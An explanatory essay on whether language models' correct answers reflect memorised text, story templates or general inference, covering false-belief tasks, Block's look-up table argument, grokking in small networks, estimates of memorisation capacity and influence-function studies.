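# Prediction versus understanding in language models: memorised answers, look-up tables and general inference

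## What does a correct answer about another person's beliefs show?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of writing to produce a plausible continuation of any text it is given, such as a question or a story. Many of the questions people ask these programs are about other people, such as what a colleague meant by an email or whether a customer knows that the price has gone up. The answers are often right, and researchers disagree about what that shows. A program trained on much of the public internet could get many such questions right by reproducing an answer from its training text or by matching a story to a familiar type, and most people would hesitate to call either of those understanding.

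The main evidence in this dispute comes from false-belief tasks, which developmental psychologists designed for young children in the 1980s. The results are easier to interpret if one knows how a model produces an answer and what the psychologists wanted their tests to rule out.

### Predicting the next word

Language models learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. One common program, for example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Given any run of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, gave a late-2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 the words "John took his hat and". The model put 31% on "left", 19% on "went", 13% on "coat" and 12% on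 "put", and spread the rest over less likely words. To write more than one word, the program picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it always picks the most likely word, it gets "John took his hat and left".

During training, the text comes from a real document, so the training program already has the true next word. Suppose it was "put", to which the model gave a probability of only 12%. A formula called the loss function converts that probability into a penalty, usually its negative logarithm, which here is −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. If the next word had been "left", which the model gave 31%, the penalty would have been −ln 0.31, or about 1.2. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the true word would have received a little more probability. It repeats this across the whole collection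 of text, which for GPT-3 was about 500 billion words. Griffin and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to about ten thousand years of fast speech. Companies now train models further on example instructions and human ratings of answers. They also build reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by Murray Shanahan, argues that a model only ever answers questions about words. On this view, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words tend to follow that phrase in public English text, and "Neil Armstrong" is the answer to that question.

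But the penalty depends only on the probabilities, not on how the model computes them. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) points out that each setting of the parameters amounts to a particular algorithm for computing them. One setting might recite a passage and another might work the answer out, but both get the same penalty if they put the same probability on the true word. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) objects to the word "just". A strict enough critic could say that a model doesn't even predict words and only crunches numbers. If the training objective is a good reason to say more than "number cruncher", the paper argues, similar reasons favour saying more than "next-token predictor". That seems right, but it doesn't establish which algorithm a given model has learned.

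### Theory of mind and the false-belief tasks

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because it yields predictions. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videos of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and then offered her two photographs, one showing the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

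The argument about language models closely resembles one about how Sarah, a chimpanzee, chose photographs to complete events she had seen on video. Premack and Woodruff could dismiss the idea that she matched objects in the video to objects in the photograph, since every object appeared in every scene. It was harder to rule out that she recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, because she had spent years reaching for things in her own cage. They thought that such associations do guide expectations in highly familiar situations, but that novel situations call for a theory.

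Commentators on the paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, noticed another problem, which is that an onlooker can sometimes predict what a person will do without thinking about the person's beliefs. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) gives the example of a hungry person looking for chocolate that is in a basket. An onlooker who knows where the chocolate is can predict that the person will try the basket. The prediction becomes informative when the person is wrong about where the chocolate is, because a prediction based on the person's belief then differs from one based on the chocolate's actual location.

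In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a test of whether children can work out what another person believes. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used the version that became standard. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there.

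The other classic task uses a mislabelled container. A child sees a crayon box, says it must hold crayons, and opens it to find sweets. The experimenter then asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. The right answer is crayons. Many psychologists call this the Smarties task, after the brand of sweets whose tube some experimenters used.

Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of such tasks and found that children go from below chance to above chance during the preschool years. Three-year-olds score below chance because they typically say that the character will look where the object really is, rather than guessing. A child who gets past this error seems to have grasped that people act on their beliefs, which can be false. Experimenters usually add control questions (where is the marble really? where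 did Sally put it?) to exclude children who lost track of the story.

*Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987), by Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer, tested three other explanations for the younger children's errors: that they forget the facts, that they don't know what people would normally expect, or that they misread the question. The researchers instead favoured the view that the children lacked the relevant concept. Bloom and German were less convinced, because the task also requires memory, attention and an understanding of the difference between where Sally *will* look and where she *should* look. Although their paper argues against the test, they accepted that passing it is informative.

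That inference from success rests on a usually unstated assumption that the child has not memorised the answer. A four-year-old has probably not met hundreds of written stories about Sally and Anne with the answers attached. A language model may well have, since stories of this type are common in training text, as Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) note in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. Psychologists designed the task so that children could not pass by simply reporting the real state of the world, but they did not design it to rule out remembered answers. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, argues on similar grounds that one can trust the test for people and still doubt a machine that passes it, because what is known about how each is likely to work is also evidence.

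### Three ways to the same answer

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (2022) a story about a moved object. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark takes the cat out, puts it in a box and goes to work. John comes home, not knowing what happened. GPT-3.5 had to complete the sentence "John thinks that the cat is in the", and it gave "basket" a probability of 98%.

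The model might have used a stored answer. In that case, its training text contained this story, or one nearly the same, ending in "basket", and the model reproduced that word without using the information that John was absent.

Or the model might have used a story template. In many stories in the training text, somebody puts a thing in one place and leaves, somebody else moves it, and the right answer is the original place. A model could learn this pattern with blanks for the names, the thing and the places. It would then fill in "John", "cat" and "basket" and answer "basket", without checking whether John could have found out about the move.

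A model using general inference would work from the facts of this story. John put the cat in the basket, so he believes it is there. Mark moves it to the box while John is out, and nobody tells him. When John returns, he can't see the cat inside the box, so he has no reason to change his mind and still thinks it is in the basket. The same reasoning works with more people, or with facts other than where things are.

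A model could reach "basket" through a memorised answer, a look-up table or general inference, so the correct answer doesn't show which one it used. The three can produce different answers when somebody changes the story.

| Change to the story | Right answer | Stored answer | Story template | General inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mark become Amina and Luis | Basket | Basket, if a near match is enough; otherwise unreliable | Basket | Basket |
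| Both containers are transparent, and John looks around the room | Box | Basket | Basket | Box |
| A firm changes its door code while the bookkeeper is on holiday; which code will she try? | The old code | Unreliable | Unreliable, if the template needs an object and two containers | The old code |

Changing the names is a weak test because it detects only a model that needs nearly the exact wording, and a model using a template would pass easily. Keeping the object in view is more revealing because it reverses the right answer while leaving most of the wording the same. A model that relies on the familiar pattern should then give the wrong answer fairly confidently. A model capable of general inference could also fail, for example if it doesn't connect transparent plastic with being able to see the cat. A new setting leaves no familiar wording to copy, but how much it reveals depends on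 how new it is. The door-code story still has a person who leaves and a fact that changes, so a sufficiently abstract template would cover it. A template with enough blanks, and enough conditions about who saw what, is a general procedure, so it is probably better to ask how wide a range of cases a model can handle than to look for a sharp line between templates and general inference.

There are also simpler shortcuts. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) imagine that Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there.

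One remedy is to pair each story with a true-belief version, in which the first character stays and watches the move. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, did this with 192 newer passages, half of them true-belief versions. Each ended in an unfinished sentence such as "John believes the book is in the", and they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the original and new places. A model that always favours the original place gets every false-belief story right and every true-belief story wrong, scoring 50% overall. Across 41 open-weight models (models with public parameters) from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families, all released between 2023 and 2025, average accuracy was 56.4%. The best, from the OLMo 2 family, reached 74.5%, against about 82.7% for people. The sample left out the strongest commercial models,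 so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. They do show that reporting only the false-belief half could overstate a model's ability. Even a model that scored high on both halves could be using a template that includes whether the character was present.

### General competence and understanding

Arguments about these results often confuse two questions. The first is whether a model has a procedure that also works on unfamiliar cases. The second is whether having such a procedure would amount to understanding what John believes. Experiments provide direct evidence about the first question, but it is much less clear that any number of correct answers could settle the second.

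Ullman imagines a machine that correctly answers a hundred multiplication problems like 3 × 7 and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score of more than 99% would be misleading, because the failure suggests that it memorised its answers. If it instead gave the correct answer, 55,593, and went on to calculate every other product correctly, its competence would be general. A pocket calculator can do the same within the limits of its display, but few people think that it understands arithmetic.

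Generality is a property of the procedure that produces the answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation, which would give the right outputs without working anything out. Hu and colleagues therefore separate whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it computes them in the same way, and they want researchers to put more effort into studying the computation. But a model could have a fully general procedure that differs from the human one, just as a calculator multiplies by a different method from a person working on paper. People who agree on all the test results can still disagree about whether understanding requires the human procedure.

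*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) reports that some researchers attribute the models' successes to imitating the ability to reason about other people's beliefs rather than possessing it. The word "imitation" tends to hide the difference between two possible claims. One is that the model will fail on unfamiliar stories, which researchers can test. The other is that the model would lack understanding even if it never failed, which needs an argument about what understanding is.

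Psychologists face a similar problem with children and animals. Butterfill and Apperly argue in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013) that someone could keep track of what others see, know and believe, within limits, without representing those states as beliefs. This simpler ability would be enough to pass many false-belief tasks.

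## Could a look-up table pass the test without understanding?

A look-up table can pass a test because it stores an output for every possible input, and it does no computation beyond retrieving them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used an enormous imaginary table to argue that sensible conversation, however long, doesn't guarantee that the speaker is intelligent. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all. If he is right, correct answers about where Sally will look for her marble don't guarantee intelligence either.

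### The machine that stores every conversation

Block was attacking a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block thought the judge was a weak point, because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by spotting keywords. If a user mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program privately.

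So Block removed the judge and gave his opponents, the behaviourists, the best definition he could. It defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. "Capacity" covers people who could respond sensibly but don't, such as someone playing dumb. Block even granted that "sensible" could be defined without relying on the idea of intelligence. The usual objection to a behavioural definition is that the behaviour can be faked, as when an actor fakes pain without feeling any, but it is difficult to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly without having some.

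Block designed his machine to pass the test without understanding. Two parties can type only a finite number of different exchanges to each other in an hour, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. Block imagines a very large team of programmers who go through all these exchanges and record on tape the ones in which the second party's remarks are sensible. To keep those remarks consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

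When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this until the hour is up. In a smaller version, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening, then one reply to each thing the judge could say next, and so on, which produces a branching tree.

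This machine meets the definition because it has a sensible reply ready for anything the judge could type. But it only matches strings of letters, and Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He therefore argued that the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He called this doctrine psychologism. Philosophers nicknamed the machine Blockhead, and many courses on the philosophy of AI start from psychologism, according to Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

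The idea is older than Block's paper. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) traces it to the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. They remarked in 1956 that a machine with an arbitrarily chosen response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking, but not the ordinary meaning of the word.

Block claimed only that at least one way of producing the right replies doesn't count as intelligence. He didn't think that an intelligent system must work the way people do. If Martians talked, traded and made films as well as humans, he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds ran on different principles. Nor did he deny intelligence to every program that manipulates symbols, as John Searle did with his Chinese room argument. He admitted that he couldn't say exactly what the machine lacked, beyond a certain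 "richness" of information processing. But one can reject a definition of intelligence without having a better one, just as one can reject a definition of life that makes paper clips alive.

### How large the table would be

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, so we can estimate the size of the table. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each position in an exchange could hold any of them. There are therefore 50,000⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²³⁵⁰, possible exchanges of 500 tokens, which is a little under 400 words.

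Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each step, there would still be 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences. The tree version of Block's machine is smaller because it stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge writes half of the tokens, the tree has about 10²⁵⁰ branches.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its training text contained about 500 billion tokens. A model a million times larger, with a million times as much training text, would still have fewer than 10¹⁸ of each, far too few for one parameter per branch of the tree. Building a bigger model helps very little, because every ten extra tokens from the judge make the tree ten billion times larger.

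Other estimates also give a table too large to fit in the observable universe. Block used the psychologist George Miller's estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, and assumed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of a hundred such sentences could then go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimated that a judge limited to 500 characters, mostly common words, could type about 10³⁶⁷ different messages in a single turn. The observable universe contains only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubes one Planck length across, the tiny scale at which current theories of space break down.

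### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block didn't think it mattered whether anyone could build the look-up table. The behaviourist definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so a single coherent counterexample refutes it. Block (2010) repeated this point in an online comment, where he agreed that the machine is impossible. He gave a similar answer to critics who said that the machine works only because the test has a time limit, replying that people need a limit too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years.

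In the original paper, Block also suggested that the machine might be physically possible after all, in some region where matter is infinitely divisible and a tape of any length would fit inside a head. Shieber answers that modern physics rules this out, because the surface area of a region limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. Block's conceptual point doesn't depend on this suggestion, and Shieber accepts the point.

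What to conclude about an actual machine that passes the test is a separate question. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argued in 2009 that Turing never offered a definition of thinking. On their view, he needed to claim only that machines that do well in his test think in the actual world, where Block's machine doesn't exist. Daniel Dennett had made a related objection to Block in 1978, proposing that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without needing exponentially more resources.

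Block replied that this amendment concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system, as psychologism says a definition of intelligence must. He also thought the condition was ad hoc, and that people might fail it, since human brains may only postpone the combinatorial explosion for long enough to get through a conversation. Shieber seems right that it isn't ad hoc, since a ban on exponentially large storage is a precise way of requiring that the system hasn't memorised its replies. With the amendment, Block and Dennett are closer than they first appear, because both think the process matters. The remaining question is how much a judge can learn about the process from the replies alone.

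Shieber thinks a judge can learn a lot from a sample of questions. He borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which someone becomes nearly certain of a claim by asking random questions. Suppose a machine gives sensible replies to three quarters of a random sample of questions. A machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible questions might get that score by luck, but the chance is below 1 in 500 for a sample of 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a sample of 1,000. The judge can therefore infer that the machine could also have handled a large share of the questions nobody asked, and a look-up table would need rows for all of those too.

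Shieber then estimates how long a conversation must be before such a table would no longer fit in the universe. He assumes that the universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, which is a generous limit. English text carries about one bit of information per character, because most letters are easy to guess from what came before. On those figures, the table would not fit if it covered conversations longer than about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute. If the storage limit were a thousand orders of magnitude higher, a conversation of about 800 words would still exceed it.

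Multiplication gives a simpler example of the same reasoning. There are about 10²⁰⁰ pairs of hundred-digit numbers, too many to store in a table, so a device that correctly multiplies pairs picked at random must be calculating the products.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, added that the machine has to fetch its replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a very large memory takes a long time to consult. This lowers the limit to about 27 seconds of conversation and removes the need to assume anything about the age of the universe. Shieber calculated that a memory one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, would cover less than six seconds of conversation, or about nineteen words.

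These results rule out a table, but as Shieber acknowledges, they don't show that whatever passes the test is intelligent. Block had already described other devices that might pass without thinking, including a robot that works out what a particular person would say by applying a complete theory of that person's psychology. Such a robot wouldn't need an exponentially large memory. But Block's argument that the robot doesn't think is much weaker than his argument against the table, and he later told Shieber that the claim went too far.

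*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns the objection to memorising into a measure. For a look-up table, the measure is the logarithm of the number of entries divided by the table's size in bits. A table of replies to every 100-word conversation drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and score practically zero. The low score captures what seems wrong with Block's machine. But a pocket calculator would score high because it is compact, so a high score wouldn't settle whether a system understands.

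### Whose intelligence is in the table?

Block said that all the intelligence his machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. He compared the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. Jones's brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant himself.

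Block did not think this argument ruled out intelligence in all programs, even though people write them. He argued that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could come up with replies that nobody had thought of. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents.

Authorship can't be the whole explanation, though. In a footnote, Block imagines an identical machine that came into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers. He says it would be just as unintelligent, because it would still only match strings. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its internal process.

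McDermott, a computer scientist, questions whether the machine lacks intelligence. He agrees that a table written by a team of people would merely relay their thoughts after a delay. But he imagines a program that accurately models a human mind. In one hour it could pass through only a finite number of states, so an automatic procedure could in principle compute its replies in every possible conversation and store them in a table. No person would have composed any of the replies. McDermott regards this table as an optimised version of the program, equally intelligent but able to converse for only an hour. He argues that anyone who would attribute beliefs to the program should also attribute them to the table.

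This argument is ingenious, but it probably doesn't show that the table understands. Suppose a calculator printed every product up to 1,000 × 1,000. Reading an answer from the printout would always give the same result as the calculator, but it would involve no multiplication because the calculator had already done it. Similarly, the program that modelled a mind would have done any thinking while it filled the table. McDermott responds that people wrongly focus on the small program that searches the table, when they should compare the whole table to a person. It is hard to be confident either way, because intuitions about an object with 10²⁵⁰ branches don't deserve much trust.

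When a language model reproduces a stored answer about John and the cat, whoever wrote the original story worked out what John believed, and the model is in Jones's position. But if the model has learned a procedure that gives right answers about situations nobody has written about, there is no author to credit with those answers.

### Large conversations and small tests

A language model gives sensible replies to far more conversations than it could store, so it must compute at least part of each reply. It therefore can't literally be a look-up table for whole conversations, although Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, reports that some critics have argued or assumed that language models are little more than look-up tables with an element of chance.

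In a trivial sense, any language model is equivalent to a look-up table. The same text always leads to the same probabilities for the next token, at least in principle, so one could define a table with a row for every possible text, just as one could for a pocket calculator's inputs. But the model doesn't contain this table. It computes each row when given the corresponding text, using vastly fewer numbers than the table has rows.

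The size argument no longer holds when the test is short and public. A table for a test of a hundred false-belief stories needs only a hundred rows. At a hundred words each, the stories come to ten thousand words, or about one forty-millionth of GPT-3's training text. Pruss (2024) proposes repairing the Turing test by limiting a machine's memory to within a factor of ten of human memory. That limit would exclude Block's machine but not a table of a hundred rows.

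Shieber's probabilities don't help with a public test either, because they assume that the judge picks questions at random from everything a judge could ask. If the judge knowingly sticks to topics the machine was programmed to handle, as in a rigged product demonstration, the transcript looks impressive to an outsider but is almost no evidence of how the machine would handle other topics. A language model can get the same advantage by accident, because a company that collects training text from the internet may pick up a published test along with its answers.

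Story templates save even more space. If each of the five blanks in the moved-object template has a thousand options, the template covers 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, stories. A strict table would need a separate row for each one.

McDermott discusses a similar shortcut, in which a program saves a name and inserts it later. If a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to recall it, a strict table needs a separate set of branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name, but a program with the shortcut needs only one set. McDermott doesn't allow the shortcut in the machine, because he thinks a program with such devices is no longer the exhaustive table that Block's argument requires.

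Block suggested that a modest number of stored conversations "plus a bag of tricks" might do as well as an ordinary person, since people get bored and misread things. McDermott replied that nobody had built such a program, and that anyone who seriously tried would end up doing real research on language and knowledge. Language models now hold long conversations, but this doesn't show which of the two was right, because training, not a designer, produced whatever mixture of stored answers, templates and general procedures a model uses.

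Yetman argues that the mixture includes more than memorised text and table look-up. He proposes that an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions. The state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it lets the system behave reliably when minor details change, and the state helps to cause that behaviour. In the story of John and the cat, such a state might represent where John last saw the cat, and changing it would change the answer. Yetman concludes that representations of this general kind drive some of what language models do, but he leaves open whether they amount to beliefs or understanding.

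## Can learning to predict text produce general rules?

A model can receive the same penalty in training whether it stores answers or learns a rule, but a rule can require fewer parameters. For ten thousand stories about moved objects, the model would have to store ten thousand endings, none of which would help with the next story, whereas a single rule linking what a character saw to what the character believes would cover them all. Since a model has a fixed number of parameters, it can use the ones this frees to predict other text.

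Sometimes, though, storing answers is better than learning a rule. No rule gives the year a particular library opened, and a rule that covers only three or four cases may take up more space than three or four stored entries. Training should therefore produce a mixture of stored entries and rules. Researchers first saw in detail how a network moves from stored entries to a rule by studying very small networks that learned arithmetic.

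### How a small network learned to add

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37, because the count returns to 0 after 112. A complete look-up table would cover 113 × 113, or 12,769, questions. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on parts of tables like this. Some of the networks learned to answer the remaining questions correctly, long after they had got every training question right. The researchers called this delayed jump "grokking".

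A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network was computing. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind nearly all language models, on 30% of the table, about 3,830 entries, and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got all the training entries right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen entries rose to nearly 100%, which a table of only the training entries couldn't have achieved.

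The network added numbers by treating them as rotations. On a dial with 113 marks, the number 100 is 100/113 of a full turn and 50 is 50/113 of a turn. Together they make 150/113 of a turn, or one full turn plus 37/113, so the dial points to 37. Starting again at 113 needs no separate step, because a full turn brings the dial back to where it began.

In place of a dial, the network used sines and cosines. It represented each number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. It then combined the two inputs using an identity from school trigonometry:

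cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

A similar identity gives the sine. Finally, the network scored each candidate answer *c* as cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.

A single dial separates the candidates poorly. With *k* = 1, the wrong answers 36 and 38 would each score 0.998, while the right answer, 37, would score 1. The network used five dials, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. The right answer scores 1 on every dial, for a total of 5. If the dials count equally, an answer that is off by one scores 0.71 on the first dial but gets negative scores on the other four, for a total of about −2.

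Regular patterns in a network's parameters could be a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network's answers depended on the five frequencies. Removing these frequencies from the network's output reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. This is strong evidence that the network answered by rotation.

Once they knew the mechanism, the researchers could trace how it formed during training. The network memorised the training entries in its first 1,400 passes. The rotation mechanism developed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, but scores on unseen questions stayed low. They rose sharply only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised entries. For thousands of passes, the network therefore contained both a partial table and a fairly well-developed rule, but its test scores alone would not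 have revealed the rule.

The penalty for wrong predictions wasn't enough to produce this change. Nanda and colleagues also applied weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and their networks never generalised on this task without it or some similar pressure. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network needs larger parameters for each additional example it memorises, if it is to give all the stored answers with the same confidence. The rule needs parameters of the same size however many examples it covers. Weight decay should therefore favour memorising when the training set is small, and the rule when the set is above some critical size.

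This explanation led to the surprising prediction that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. Varma and colleagues took a network that had generalised and continued training it on a small enough part of the data. It went back to memorising, and its accuracy on unseen questions fell sharply. Near the critical size, they also trained a network whose accuracy on unseen questions settled at 83%, apparently because the two methods were competing inside it.

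Researchers have since found similar solutions elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that used the same trigonometry when the sums were given as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains how networks do modular multiplication, where earlier researchers had found no pattern and suspected a messier algorithm. When the number of hours is prime, every number on the clock except 0 is a power of one fixed number, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. On a seven-hour clock, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The pattern shows up only when one arranges the numbers by exponent, so failing to find a rule inside a network is weak evidence that there isn't one.

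These networks had an easier job than a language model, because each learned a single task with an exact rule and a few thousand possible questions. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined ordinary arithmetic in several language models and found that they relied on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a clean algorithm or memorised sums. The heuristics are neurons that each respond to a simple feature, such as whether one of the numbers falls in a certain range. For 47 + 38, one neuron might favour answers in the eighties and another might favour answers ending in 5, which together pick out 85. A bag of heuristics covers many sums that the model has never seen, but it can still fail where the heuristics combine badly. It is probably a better picture of what to expect from a language model than the rotating dials.

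### How much a model can store

Small networks can afford to memorise everything first. Language models can't, and researchers have estimated by how much they fall short.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, first trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on sequences of randomly chosen tokens. No rule can predict a random token, so a model that predicts one better than chance must have stored something about that sequence. The researchers added up how much each model had stored about its training set. As they enlarged the training set, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for storage.

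Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented facts instead of random tokens and found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact a thousand times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. The disagreement matters little when comparing either result with a real training set.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model that Meta released in 2024. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Each token carries about four bits of information, at about one bit per character and four characters per token.

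| | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can store | 8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits | 28.8 billion |
| What the training text contains | 15 trillion tokens × 4 bits | 60 trillion |
| A test of a hundred short stories | 13,000 tokens × 4 bits | 52,000 |

The training text contains about 2,000 times as much information as the model can store. Even if the model used all its capacity to memorise text, it could hold only about 7 billion of the 15 trillion tokens, or about 4 billion at 2 bits per parameter. It therefore has to predict nearly all of its training text from patterns that many passages share.

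The model still has room to store a short public test, since a hundred stories would take up less than 1/500,000 of its capacity.

Morris and colleagues then looked at what happens when ordinary text exceeds a model's capacity. A model that completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" correctly might have seen that line in training, or it might be able to calculate powers. To separate these possibilities, the researchers counted as memorised only the information that helped a model predict a passage better than a reference model trained on much more text. Models memorised more as the researchers added text, until the text exceeded their capacity. After that, memorisation of individual passages declined and predictions of new text improved. The paper mentions one theory, without proving it, that a full model can improve further only by sharing information between passages.

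Morris and colleagues also gave models the beginning of a training passage and checked whether they could complete it word for word. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every passage from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on large datasets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, which suggests that the passages they could still complete were predictable. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates from the training data, so this result does not cover a famous story that appears on hundreds of web pages, where each copy gives the model another chance to memorise it.

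Limited capacity can't fully explain why networks learn rules, however. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied had about 227,000 parameters, calculated from its dimensions. If it could store roughly 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity was about 800,000 bits. All 12,769 answers in the addition table take only about 87,000 bits, so the network could have stored the whole table nine times over. It still learned the rule, because weight decay penalises large weights and the rule needed smaller weights than memorisation did.

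### Which documents lie behind an answer?

Capacity estimates concern a model as a whole. To find out where a particular answer came from, one could remove a document from the training text, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with a technique called influence functions. For a given answer and document, the estimate is

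g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Here each g measures how the prediction penalty for that piece of text changes with each parameter, and H measures the curvature of the penalty on the whole training text. The score is high when adjustments that make the document more likely also make the answer more likely.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 80 questions for each model. Forty questions were factual, such as which mountain is the tallest and how tall it is, and forty required simple mathematics. Both models had to find the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one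 solved linear equations.

For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. They found instructions instead. For the slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger.

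The scores also showed that a document with a strong influence on the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to other slope questions, even though the numbers were different. Most factual questions showed no such overlap. Questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show it either, so similar wording is unlikely to be the main reason for the overlap.

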